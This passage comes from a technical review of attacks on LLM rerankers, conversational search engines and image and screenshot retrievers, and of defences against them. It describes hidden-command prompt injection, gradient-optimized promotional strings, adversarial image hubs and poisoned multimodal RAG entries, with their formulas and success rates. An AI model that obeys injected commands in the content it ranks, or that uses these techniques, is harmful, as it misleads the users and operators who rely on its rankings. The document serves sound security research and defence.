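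Flan-T5 is the clear exception. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the answer. The other models in the table process text from left to right in a single network. Yin and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole input at once makes Flan-T5 less sensitive to a command near the end. But Flan-T5 is also from an older generation of models and was trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Resistance to commands also doesn't imply resistance to other manipulation, since single prompt words changed documents' rankings under monoT5, which is built on a closely related model. In listwise mode, Flan-T5 failed to produce valid rankings even without an attack.

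Commands were usually more effective at the end of a passage than at the start, whereas the triggers for BERT rankers usually worked best at the start. In pairwise mode, position made little difference for most models, though criteria hijacking at the start succeeded on Qwen3-32B in only 57.9% of tests. Qian and colleagues, using a smaller set of tests, had described the weakness as independent of position.

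Longer documents may also be harder to attack. Across four specialized datasets, Yin and colleagues measured the highest success rates on DBpedia, whose texts average 50 words. Success was lower on Touché-2020, where texts average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, where they average 161. A command makes up a smaller share of a longer text and may therefore have less influence. The datasets also differ in subject and in how people graded relevance, so length is only a plausible explanation.

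### The effect on a full ranking

To test the effect on search quality, Yin and colleagues had each model rerank BM25's first 100 passages in setwise mode, four at a time. They added the command to every passage that human assessors had judged irrelevant. The table shows nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results are near the top of the first ten. BM25 alone scored 0.506.

| | No attack | Objective, at end | Objective, at start | Criteria, at end | Criteria, at start |
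|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.401 | 0.185 | 0.233 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |

Across all 15 models, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.295, so an operator under this attack would usually have done better with BM25 alone. Flan-T5-XL's score barely fell. Without the attack, it ranked as well as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so its resistance doesn't come from being a poor ranker.

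This experiment resembles sabotage of a whole ranking more than spam, which tries to promote a particular page. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker would have to know which of the 100 passages were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. With so many altered passages, most groups of four probably contained at least one, and it didn't matter which altered passage won. The results therefore don't show how far a single altered page would rise.

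A smaller experiment by Qian and colleagues is closer to a spammer's situation. For each of ten searches, they took the first ten web pages from Google and had Llama 3 rank them in pairwise mode. They added a command to the end of the page the model had ranked last. Averaged over 11 versions of the ranking prompt, the page rose by about 3.5 of a possible nine places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 with the 70-billion-parameter model.

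These gains are much smaller than expected from the success rates above, and in this experiment the larger model was more resistant. Full web pages are longer than TREC passages, which may have weakened the command's effect. The experiment used only ten searches, so it gives a rough estimate at best.

### Tests on live search services

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues had tried similar attacks on conversational search engines, which are RAG systems that search the web. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories. They then asked a model to recommend a product and ranked the products by the order in which they appeared in its answer.

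For each category, they tried to promote the product with the lowest average rank by adding text to the start of its page. Another language model wrote the text through a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which repeats three steps:

1. The attacking model writes several new versions of each current text, using the results of earlier attempts.
2. The ranking model answers twice with each version, and the attack averages the product's positions.
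3. The attack keeps the best versions for the next round, or stops if one brings the product close enough to first place.

The next table shows how far the products rose. The last column gives the rise as a share of the distance to first place.

| | Average rise in places | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.1 | 76% |
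| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

The last row is a test on a live service, Sonar Large Online, a model from the search company Perplexity that could fetch web pages. Pfrommer and colleagues put altered pages on their own server and gave the model the addresses. They reused the texts written for GPT-4 Turbo and repeated each one 15 times in the page, in case the service used only part of it. The attack still covered about half of the distance to first place. Giving the model the addresses skipped the search stage, which a real attacker would have to pass.

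In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) published pages about invented products on a website and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search it for a recommendation. Some pages contained commands in tiny white text that a visitor wouldn't see. Bing Copilot recommended a camera with a hidden command 2.5 times as often as a comparable one without. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, the command raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

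In some cases, the attack needed no command. Text that greeted the search assistant and praised the product was enough.

Nestaas and colleagues also tested attacks by several sellers at once. With four competing products, a seller always did better by joining the attack than by leaving its page unchanged. Yet as more sellers joined, all the products ended up with fewer recommendations than when nobody attacked, a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several commands.

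The authors reported the problem to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections. The tests show that the attack worked on commercial services at the time, but it may no longer work.

### Optimized text without a command

A command is easy to recognize once someone looks for it. The alternative is to search for text that makes the model more likely to name the target product first. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, did this with Llama 2 and a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines. They added a string to one product's description and optimized it to minimize

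L = −log P("1. [target product]" | prompt)

P is the probability that the model begins its list of recommendations with the target product. The search used GCG, a gradient-based method much like HotFlip.

In an experiment by Kumar and Lakkaraju, a hypothetical customer wanted an affordable machine, and the model almost never recommended one that cost $199. After 100 rounds of optimizing a string of text to promote it, that machine became the top recommendation. The string's effect depended on the order in which the model received the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled them, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials and mostly made no difference in the rest. Optimizing the string over many random orders made it more reliable. The experiment used no live service, and the string was gibberish that any customer would notice.

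Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, tried to make the text less conspicuous by minimizing

E = −50 · log P(target first) + unnaturalness + 5 · banned words

The second term is lower when the words match a language model's predictions. The third penalizes words such as "top" and "recommend", which a filter might look for. Like Song and colleagues' attack, StealthRank represents each position as a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. In each of 2,000 steps, it adjusts the blends y according to

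y ← y − η∇E + ε

where η is the step size and ε is random noise that helps the search escape poor solutions. At the end, it keeps the strongest word at each position.

This last conversion can undo much of the optimization, according to Xing, Li and colleagues in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*. Their method, Rank Anything First (RAF), avoids it by choosing one real token at a time. For each position, it has two stages:

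1. It combines the gradient of the ranking loss with the language model's predictions to shortlist 512 tokens that should raise the product's rank and read naturally.
2. It computes both losses exactly for each of these tokens and picks one at random, with a strong preference for those with a low combined loss.

The combined loss is

L = 40 · L_rank + w · L_read, where w = 2 · (H_max − H) / H_max

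L_rank measures how improbable the target product's name is as the model's answer, and L_read measures how improbable the new token is as a continuation of the text. H is the entropy of the language model's predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens, and H_max is its highest possible value. Readability therefore counts most where only a few tokens would sound natural, and the attack has more freedom to improve the rank where many would.

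Both papers tested the attacks on lists of ten products with the same four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the target product's average rank across the four models and three product categories, where 1 is the best possible result.

| | Results in *StealthRank* | Results in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 4.8 | 6.2 |
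| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 3.2 | – |
| StealthRank | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| RAF | – | 3.7 |

A product ranked at random in a list of ten would have an average rank of 5.5. StealthRank's average rank in the second column is slightly worse than that, although in its own paper it appeared to bring products almost to the top. Xing and colleagues say that the earlier tests always placed the target product last in the model's input, whereas their own tests shuffled the products. But Tang and colleagues also report using random positions. They selected the text with the best rank after each round, which may have made their results look better, but it is unclear whether this explains such a large gap.

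The 5.5 is also an assumption, because Xing and colleagues didn't report the products' ranks without an attack. The true average could be worse for unpopular products or those the model leaves out. A version of RAF that optimized only readability is a better comparison. On Llama 3.1, it gave an average rank of 5.8, while the full method reached 3.7, so RAF's gains don't come simply from making the description longer.

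The two papers also measured fluency differently. Tang and colleagues computed the perplexity of the inserted text alone, which averaged between 51 and 110 for StealthRank on the ten-product lists. Xing and colleagues included the original description, which lowers the figure, and reported averages of 11 to 29 for RAF and 40 to 96 for StealthRank. Despite StealthRank's penalty on banned words, between 10% and 43% of its final texts on these lists contained one, depending on the model.

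StealthRank's texts were also fragile. In two examples, replacing one word made the model omit a product it had ranked first. Some of RAF's texts were fluent but had no effect, and others repeated phrases such as "stainless steel body" across unrelated products, which a marketplace could detect by comparing listings.

RAF's most natural texts may also be weaker evidence of a flaw in the ranker. One said a book had won the Pulitzer Prize. A customer who believed this might also rank the book higher, so the main problem in that case is that the model relies on a seller's false claim.

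### Stronger models and longer lists

Greater capability doesn't seem to protect a model against hidden commands. GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the larger models in Yin and colleagues' tests were more vulnerable than the smaller ones. But Qian and colleagues' small test with web pages suggests the opposite. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. The experiments don't compare the same model with and without a reasoning step, so they can't show whether reasoning helps.

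Optimized text has had less success against a stronger model. Xing and colleagues optimized texts for cameras on Llama 3.1, where the average rank was 3.4, then tried them on other rerankers. The average rank was between 3.3 and 3.9 on the three other small models but 5.8 on GPT-5.1, about what one would expect by chance. They describe the texts as partly effective on GPT-5.1, but without its ranks for the unaltered products there is little evidence of any effect. The result is also little evidence of how GPT-5.1 would respond to text optimized for it, since the attackers had no access to its gradients.

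Nearly all of these success rates come from very short lists. In their main tests, Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues gave the model at most four passages at once, and neither team varied this number. The product experiments used eight or ten. Short lists are realistic for setwise systems, which compare a few documents at a time, but a document has to win several of these comparisons to reach the top of a longer ranking.

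Suppose a system reranks 100 documents in a knockout tournament, in groups of four, so that a document must win four rounds to come first. If an attack succeeds in each round independently with probability *p*, it wins the tournament with probability *p*⁴. An attack that succeeds 97% of the time in a group of four would put the document first 89% of the time, but one that succeeds 70% of the time would do so only 24% of the time. Tests on short lists would therefore overstate an attack's success in the full ranking much more when its success rate is moderate than when it is close to 100%. In practice, later rounds would also be harder, because the remaining documents are more relevant.

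Most of these experiments also skipped the first search stage. Yin and colleagues added their commands after BM25 had chosen 100 passages, and the product experiments gave the target's description directly to the model. Pfrommer and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their added text didn't change a page's embedding much, so a dense retriever that already returns a page might still return it after the text is added.

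## Adversarial images and multimodal retrieval

Unlike text, an image can be changed in steps too small to see, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly. Many systems now search images with a text query or store document pages as screenshots, and anyone who can add an image to such a collection can attack it this way.

### One space for pictures and captions

An image-text retriever has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. In CLIP, the best-known example, training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, as it does with questions and passages in a dense retriever. A search for "a dog on a beach" returns the images whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. The later model ImageBind extends this to six kinds of input, including sound.

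A digital image is a grid of colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker adds a small change δ to an image x and solves

maximize cos(E(x + δ), c), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

E is the image encoder and c is the target vector, such as the centroid of a sample of queries. The limit ε is usually written as a fraction of the full range, so 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the similarity, then pulls back any value that has moved further than ε.

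Small changes to an image's colour values add up. If gᵢ is the slope of the similarity with respect to colour value i, changing every value by ε in the right direction raises the similarity by roughly ε × Σ|gᵢ|. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, while Zhong and colleagues' passages had 50 tokens.

### Turning an image into a hub

A hub is an item whose vector is close to those of very many queries, including unrelated ones. Some hubs arise by accident in high-dimensional spaces. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* how to turn any image or sound, such as an advertisement, into a hub.

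They tested the attack on 5,000 images from MS COCO, a dataset of captioned pictures, and used each image's five captions as queries, 25,000 in total. To make each hub, they averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and altered one image to bring its embedding closer to that average, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. With ImageBind as the retriever, the adversarial image ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

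One adversarial image can be retrieved for so many queries because it matches a typical caption better than the correct image does. In ImageBind, images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so an image and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.311. The adversarial image lies outside the image region and has an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with the captions.

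When both the queries and the collection are images, the hub has no such advantage. On a set of bird photographs, it ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. It reached the top ten for 67% to 91%, but the collection had only 200 images.

The main test also used only 5,000 images, whereas most of the text experiments used millions of passages. In a larger collection, more captions would probably have a genuine image that outscores the hub.

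The attack also works on sound. In a collection of 816 audio clips, an altered clip ranked first for 52% of text queries with ImageBind and 58% with AudioCLIP. In one example, a recording of a barking dog came up for the query "A classical concert".

An attacker can also target one subject. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and made hubs for individual clusters. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster and for 8.6% of all captions. Hubs made for captions with a particular word ranked first for only 28.6% of those captions, but almost never appeared for others. Both kinds were apparently tested on the captions used to make them. However, cluster hubs made only from captions in a video dataset still ranked first for 91.1% of the matching MS COCO captions.

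The next table shows how often a hub for general queries ranked first. In the last column, the attacker did not have the target model and optimized the image on the other three models together.

| | Correct image first, no attack | Hub first, with the target model | Hub first, with the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 84.4% | 76.2% |
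| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 97.6% | 0.1% |

The attack transfers well in both directions between OpenCLIP-ViT and ImageBind because ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP-ViT's core visual encoder. It almost completely failed against the other two models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this failure to transfer is a modest obstacle in practice, because most deployed systems use one of a few public encoders.

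They also tried an attack that requires only embeddings requested from the target, not a similar model. After 100,000 requests, the hub reached the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions. In a test on an image search application from Pinecone, a vector database company, they used a public version of CLIP to attack Pinecone's own variant. The hub reached the top five for 31.7% of queries, again among about 200 bird photographs.

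### Screenshots of document pages

Some document search systems encode a screenshot of each page instead of its text. This preserves tables and figures and avoids text-extraction errors. It also lets an attacker change a page's pixels without changing its words.

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, attacked two such retrievers with full access to their weights. DSE represents a page with one vector. ColPali uses many vectors for different parts of the page and matches each query token to the most similar one. The researchers compared three ways to alter a screenshot:

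- Change the pixels of the page directly.
- Optimize a separate layer of noise and add it to the page, which tends to make the page look blurred.
- Shrink the page and change only a margin around it, so that the original content stays intact.

These attacks limit either the share of the gradient used at each step or the area of the margin, but not how far a pixel may change.

The attacks first targeted groups of ten similar queries known to the attacker. All three methods moved pages that were irrelevant to the queries to first place every time among 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots. In a further test with a single page, 0.5% to 1% of the gradient or a 3% margin was enough to put the page in the top five for every query. But the share of the gradient understates how much of the page changes, because the attack can choose different pixels in each of its 3,000 steps.

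The harder test used about 30,000 training questions from Natural Questions to promote one page for 3,610 other questions. The researchers allowed the full gradient or a 20% margin, so the changes were easy to see. The table shows how often the page appeared in the results.

| | DSE, first place | DSE, top ten | ColPali, first place | ColPali, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed directly | 11.8% | 41.9% | 10.3% | 26.4% |
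| Added noise | 11.4% | 41.0% | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Margin only | 10.8% | 40.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that screenshot retrievers are notably more vulnerable than text retrievers, but that doesn't hold for every text retriever. Zhong and colleagues' attack, using one passage, succeeded on Contriever for most questions, though it almost never succeeded on DPR and ANCE.

The altered pages worked on some unfamiliar collections and not others. Across ten datasets, one page optimized for DSE reached the top five for between 0.06% and 69.2% of queries. With 100 altered pages, the range was 2.8% to 89.4%, but some of these collections are small. One has only 1,000 pages, so adding 100 would make the attacker's pages about 9% of the total.

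### A single image that also controls the answer

In a RAG system that works with screenshots, the image must also change what the language model writes. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, optimized one image for both conditions by minimizing

L = 2 · L_retrieval + L_answer

The first term falls as the image moves closer to the targeted queries and further from all others. The second falls as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's answer. The attack ran for 250 steps with a limit of 8/255, which left the altered page almost indistinguishable from the original.

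The next table shows how often the image appeared in the results from 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. GME is another retriever trained for document pages. The ranges cover three language models because the attack optimized a different image for each.

| | One known query, first place | One known query, top five | All queries, first place | All queries, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
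| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

The one-query figures come from only five starting images, so each image accounts for 20 percentage points. The contrast for all queries is much clearer. CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions, which helps a hub, while ColPali and GME mix them. ColPali's multi-vector matching also contributes. When Shereen and colleagues made ColPali average the similarities instead of using the best match for each query token, the image ranked first for 25% of queries.

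ColPali was more vulnerable in Zhuang and colleagues' test, where one page reached the top five results for 20.5% of unseen queries. Their attack had no limit on pixel changes, ran for 12 times as many steps and did not need to control the generated answer. The tests also used different document collections and versions of ColPali.

Once the image reached the language model by itself, it usually worked. In the attack on all queries, most combinations of models produced the reply "I will not reply to you!" almost word for word.

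These images never reached the top five on retrievers they had not been optimized for. Shereen and colleagues had more success with a simpler attack, asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw an image that would answer a given question falsely. The Gemini images ranked first in every trial on CLIP and GME and in 60% on ColPali, but had little effect on the answers. The GPT-5 images ranked first in only 20% to 40% of trials but influenced the answers more. The researchers attribute this partial success to the text in the images, which both the retriever and the language model can process. If so, the attack is similar to an ordinary poisoned passage presented as an image.

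### Poisoned pairs of images and text

Other systems store images together with descriptions, and users can ask about a photograph. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who submits a photograph of the White House and asks which building it shows. To make the system answer "Buckingham Palace", the attacker inserts five image-text pairs for this query.

The text in each pair starts with the user's question, followed by a description that GPT-4o wrote to support the false answer. The researchers compared two kinds of image:

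- **A copy of the user's image.** This requires no access to any model. But a photograph of the White House next to a text about Buckingham Palace would look wrong to a moderator.
- **A generated image that fits the false description.** The attacker changes its pixels, within a limit of 32/255, to bring the pair closer to the query. This requires the retriever's weights.

The tests used 50 queries on each of two collections, InfoSeek with 481,782 pairs and OVEN with 335,135. The system gave the three highest-ranked pairs to one of eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the models gave the attacker's answer to 98% of InfoSeek queries and 94% of OVEN queries with copied images. With generated images, they did so for 90% and 86%.

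On InfoSeek with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second attack succeeded on 28% of queries without pixel changes, 74% with changes of up to 8/255 and 94% with changes of up to 32/255. PoisonedRAG's method, with images generated to match its passages, succeeded on none because the retriever compares images as well as text.

As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker can fill every place in the model's input. The attack also assumes that the attacker has the user's exact image, which is plausible for a product photograph from a shop's website but not for a picture the user has just taken. Liu and colleagues found that rewording the questions had little effect on the attack with copied images, but they left the query image unchanged.

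*MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) avoids this assumption by studying systems that take only text queries. The attacker then has to make an image rank highly for a text query, as in the hub attack. According to Shereen and colleagues, the method has one version for particular queries and another for all queries. They point out that both are easier because the attacker can write the query or the false answer in the text stored with each image.

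*Vis-Poison* (2026) changes the visible content of the image. One model plans an edit that would support the false answer, a second makes the edit, and a third checks whether the result supports that answer. If it doesn't, the first model can use the feedback to plan another edit. The false claim is visible in the edited image, so a defence that removes faint pixel patterns would probably not remove it.

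### Removing or outweighing the pixel changes

Perturbations depend on exact colour values, so an operator might be able to destroy them by processing each image before indexing it. Liu and colleagues tested this with purification, in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reconstructs every image in the collection. The table shows how often the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the attacker's answer on OVEN under purification and two other defences.

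| | Copied image | Generated image with pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 88% |
| Question reworded | 95% | 87% |
| Duplicate images removed | 78% | 88% |
| Images purified | 92% | 22% |

Purification stopped most of the attacks that relied on pixel changes, but it also lowered the system's accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. This loss may be a greater obstacle than the computing time, which Liu and colleagues consider too long for large systems. Purification took about 23 hours on four GPUs, but that is about one GPU-second per image, and an operator has to process each image only once.

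Removing duplicates left one copy of the attacker's image for each query, and that copy still misled the model in most cases. The filter compared exact file hashes, so changing a single pixel in each copy would evade it.

Processing that takes less compute, such as saving the image as a compressed JPEG, has been tested less thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues combined JPEG compression with blurring, colour changes, flips and geometric distortions. Without an attack, these transformations reduced how often the correct image ranked first by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker included the same transformations in the optimization, the hub ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% with no defence. This drop is substantial, although Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that such defences fail. The test also doesn't show what a single resize or JPEG save would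 do, which matters because many websites already re-encode uploaded images. Shereen and colleagues left JPEG compression to future work.

Another defence leaves the images alone and corrects their scores. Querybank normalization keeps a set of typical queries b and looks for images that appear at the top for any of them. When one of these images ranks first for a new query q, the system replaces its similarity s(q, g) with

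exp(β · s(q, g)) ÷ Σ exp(β · s(b, g))

The sum covers the typical queries most similar to the image g, and β controls the strength of the correction. A hub is close to many typical queries, so its sum is large and its score falls. In Zhang and colleagues' test on ImageBind, the correction cut the share of captions for which a general hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero, and slightly improved ordinary search. Hubs for a single cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of their captions, because few typical queries were close to them. The system also has to update its calculations whenever someone adds an image, because a new hub goes uncorrected until it does.

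Shereen and colleagues tried to catch the attack after retrieval by asking a vision-language model whether the images and the answer were relevant to the query. Two of the three models they tested as judges rejected almost all the attacks. An attacker could fool a particular judge by optimizing the image against it, and the researchers conclude that judges do not make the system more robust. But images optimized against one judge did not fool the others, so the defence could still help if the attacker doesn't know which model the operator uses.

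## Training rankers to resist altered documents

Developers can retrain a ranker so that altering a document raises its rank less. The usual method is adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and use the altered documents as extra examples. If a passage ranked 40th before an attack swapped some of its words, the model should learn to keep it 40th.

### Two kinds of ranking error

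Adversarial training can make ordinary search worse, because rankers learn from small differences in wording and some of those differences matter. Human judges found that PRADA's synonyms often changed a document's meaning slightly, so a model that learns to ignore every such swap probably ignores some useful information.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, analyse this trade-off by splitting a ranker's error in two:

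robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered documents that the model ranks incorrectly. The boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that a permitted synonym swap could move. If a model misplaces two documents out of ten, and swaps could move three of the other eight, the natural error is 20%, the boundary error is 30%, and the robust error, which is their sum, is 50%. Ordinary training directly reduces only the natural error. A model can order documents correctly with scores so close that one swap reverses them.

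Measuring the boundary error requires knowing the correct position of every document, but datasets have relevance labels for very few. Liu and colleagues prove that this error can't exceed the share of documents whose position some permitted swap would change, whether or not that position was correct. Calculating this upper limit doesn't require relevance labels, so a developer can reduce it using unlabelled passages.

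Their method, PIAT, minimizes

L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv

L_nat is an ordinary ranking loss, which falls as relevant passages score higher than irrelevant ones. L_adv compares the model's ranking of a list before and after an attack on some of its passages. λ sets the balance, and was 0.5 in the main tests. One version of the second term is

L_adv = −log P(original order, given the scores after the attack)

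P is the probability of drawing the documents in their original order if they are drawn one at a time, each with a chance proportional to the exponential of its score. For three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0, P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If an attack raises the third document's score from 0 to 3, P falls to 0.03 and the loss rises to 3.5.

PRADA's attack produced the training examples, making up to 20 swaps per passage in ten passages for each of 100,000 queries. The next table shows the results for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO. Quality is the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten, multiplied by 100. The last two rows use different versions of L_adv, and the bottom row uses the version given above.

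| | Quality, no attack | Quality, under attack | Attacked passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.3 | 32.3 | 92.1% |
| Extra training on random synonym swaps | 37.1 | 33.2 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.4 | 34.5 | 55.1% |
| PIAT, ListNet loss | 38.9 | 37.3 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE loss | 39.1 | 37.1 | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered quality by about one point, while PIAT slightly improved it. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the unlabelled passages. When they gave L_adv much more weight relative to the other term, quality dropped noticeably with little gain in robustness.

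More than a third of the attacked passages still rose in the ranking, even though PIAT had trained the ranker on the same kind of attack. The researchers left other attacks to future work.

### A guarantee against synonym swaps

A model that resists the attacks its developer tried may still fail against a stronger attack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who also developed PRADA, therefore looked for a defence with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, they call a ranker certified top-K robust for a query if an attacker cannot move any document from below position K into the top K by replacing its words with synonyms from a fixed list. The attacker may replace every word in the document.

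Testing all the combinations is impossible. A 58-word passage with five options per word has more than 10⁴⁰ versions. Their method, CertDR, instead replaces the ranker f, whose scores lie between 0 and 1, with a smoothed ranker:

f̄(q, d) = average of f(q, R) over random versions R of the document d

Each random version replaces every word independently with one drawn from a small set of its nearest synonyms, which includes the word itself. The proof then has three steps:

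1. **Compare the replacement sets of two synonyms.** Suppose the set for "car" is car, auto, vehicle and automobile, and the set for "automobile" is automobile, car, auto and motorcar. They share three words out of four, an overlap of 0.75. When the random draw lands on a shared word, the attacker's swap has made no difference.
2. **Limit the rise in a document's score.** Let o_w be the smallest overlap between a word and any of its synonyms. The chance that no swap makes a difference is at least the product of these overlaps. Since no score can exceed 1, the smoothed score can rise by at most o_d = 1 − Π o_w.
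3. **Compare positions K and K + 1.** Every document below position K has a smoothed score no higher than that of the document at K + 1. None of them can enter the top K if

f̄(q, d_K) − f̄(q, d_{K+1}) > the largest o_d among the lower documents

The guarantee holds even if attackers alter all the lower-ranked documents at once, because the limit applies to each separately. But the required lead grows quickly with the number of words that have synonyms. If 50 words each have an overlap of 0.99, the document at position K must lead by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overlap is 0.90, it must lead by more than 0.99.

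Wu and colleagues estimated the smoothed scores from 1,000 random versions and accepted a certificate only at 95% confidence. The table shows the share of 200 MS MARCO queries they could certify.

| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
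| 20 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Fewer than one query in six gets a guarantee for the top result, and fewer than one in ten gets one for the first page. A query without a guarantee isn't necessarily easy to attack, since the proof may be too conservative to cover it.

Smoothing also reduces search quality. On the long documents, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 44.3 to 36.4. It fell to 22.6 when the researchers didn't first train BERT on randomly altered documents. Scoring many versions of each document takes far more computing time.

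PRADA's success rate on long documents was 96.7% without a defence and 40.0% with CertDR. These figures aren't comparable, because the second covers only the six of 200 queries (3%) that had a certificate for the top ten. Some attacks on those six queries could still succeed without breaking the guarantee, since any rise in rank counts as a success.

The certificate also does not cover most of the attacks described so far, including inserted triggers, pasted queries, advertisements added to relevant pages, new passages and hidden commands. Nor does it cover synonyms missing from the defender's list, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to that list.

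### Hiding words instead of swapping them

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, tried to remove the need for a synonym list. Their ranker scores many copies of a document, each with a different random selection of words hidden, and averages the results. If the attacker has changed R of the T words and each copy leaves k words visible, the chance that a copy hides every changed word is

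C(T − R, k) ÷ C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Such copies are the same as copies of the original, so only the remaining copies can raise the average. This works for any replacement word.

However, this limit is loose enough that a few changed words could still raise the average a great deal. A copy that shows 23 words of a 58-word passage hides a single changed word 60% of the time, but if five words are changed, it hides all of them only 7% of the time. Even so, Liu and colleagues report guarantees for over 20% of top-ten results against changes to as much as 30% of the text.

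Their formula also divides the possible rise by the number of ways to hide the words. In this example that number has 16 digits, so the division reduces the possible rise to almost nothing. The average already accounts for the number of ways, so the extra division looks like a mistake, and the certified figures are hard to trust.

The method may still help in practice because it barely lowers ranking quality. With 60% of the words hidden, the ranker's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 34.1, compared with 34.3 without the defence. However, the operator has to score many copies of each document (the researchers tested 50, 100 and 200).

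### Larger models or more training data

If robustness improved with scale, operators could wait for better models. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, trained BERT retrievers with between 0.5 million and just over 80 million parameters, and varied the training data from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages. They measured a loss that is low when the model separates the right passage from 256 others, and fitted it with

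L = (A ÷ N)^a + δ

N is the number of parameters or training pairs, and the other letters are fitted constants. With a larger exponent a, the loss falls faster as N grows, while δ is the part of the loss that remains however large N becomes.

For retrievers with ordinary training, the loss under synonym swaps varied too erratically for the formula to fit. After adversarial training, it followed the formula fairly well, with these exponents:

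| | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Search under synonym swaps | 1.14 | 0.80 |

By these figures, doubling the model's size cuts the reducible part of the loss under attack by 55%, and doubling the data cuts it by 43%. Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite, that robustness depends more on data, while search quality depends more on model size. They also count performance on unfamiliar subjects and kinds of text as robustness, and they base their conclusion on those tests. Their results for altered documents don't support it.

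Neither a larger model nor more training data is likely to help much beyond the range tested. The formula fitted to model size gives the largest BERT a loss of about 0.224 under attack, of which a bigger model could remove only 0.004. The fit is also imprecise, because the formula fitted to training data gives a loss of about 0.09 for the same model with nearly all the data, and the two formulas should agree.

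The team also proposes Pareto training, which rebalances the ordinary and adversarial losses at every step. They estimate that, with a budget of $5,000, it makes scaling about 2.5 times as efficient. This estimate combines results on unfamiliar subjects with results under attack, so the gain against attacks alone is unclear.

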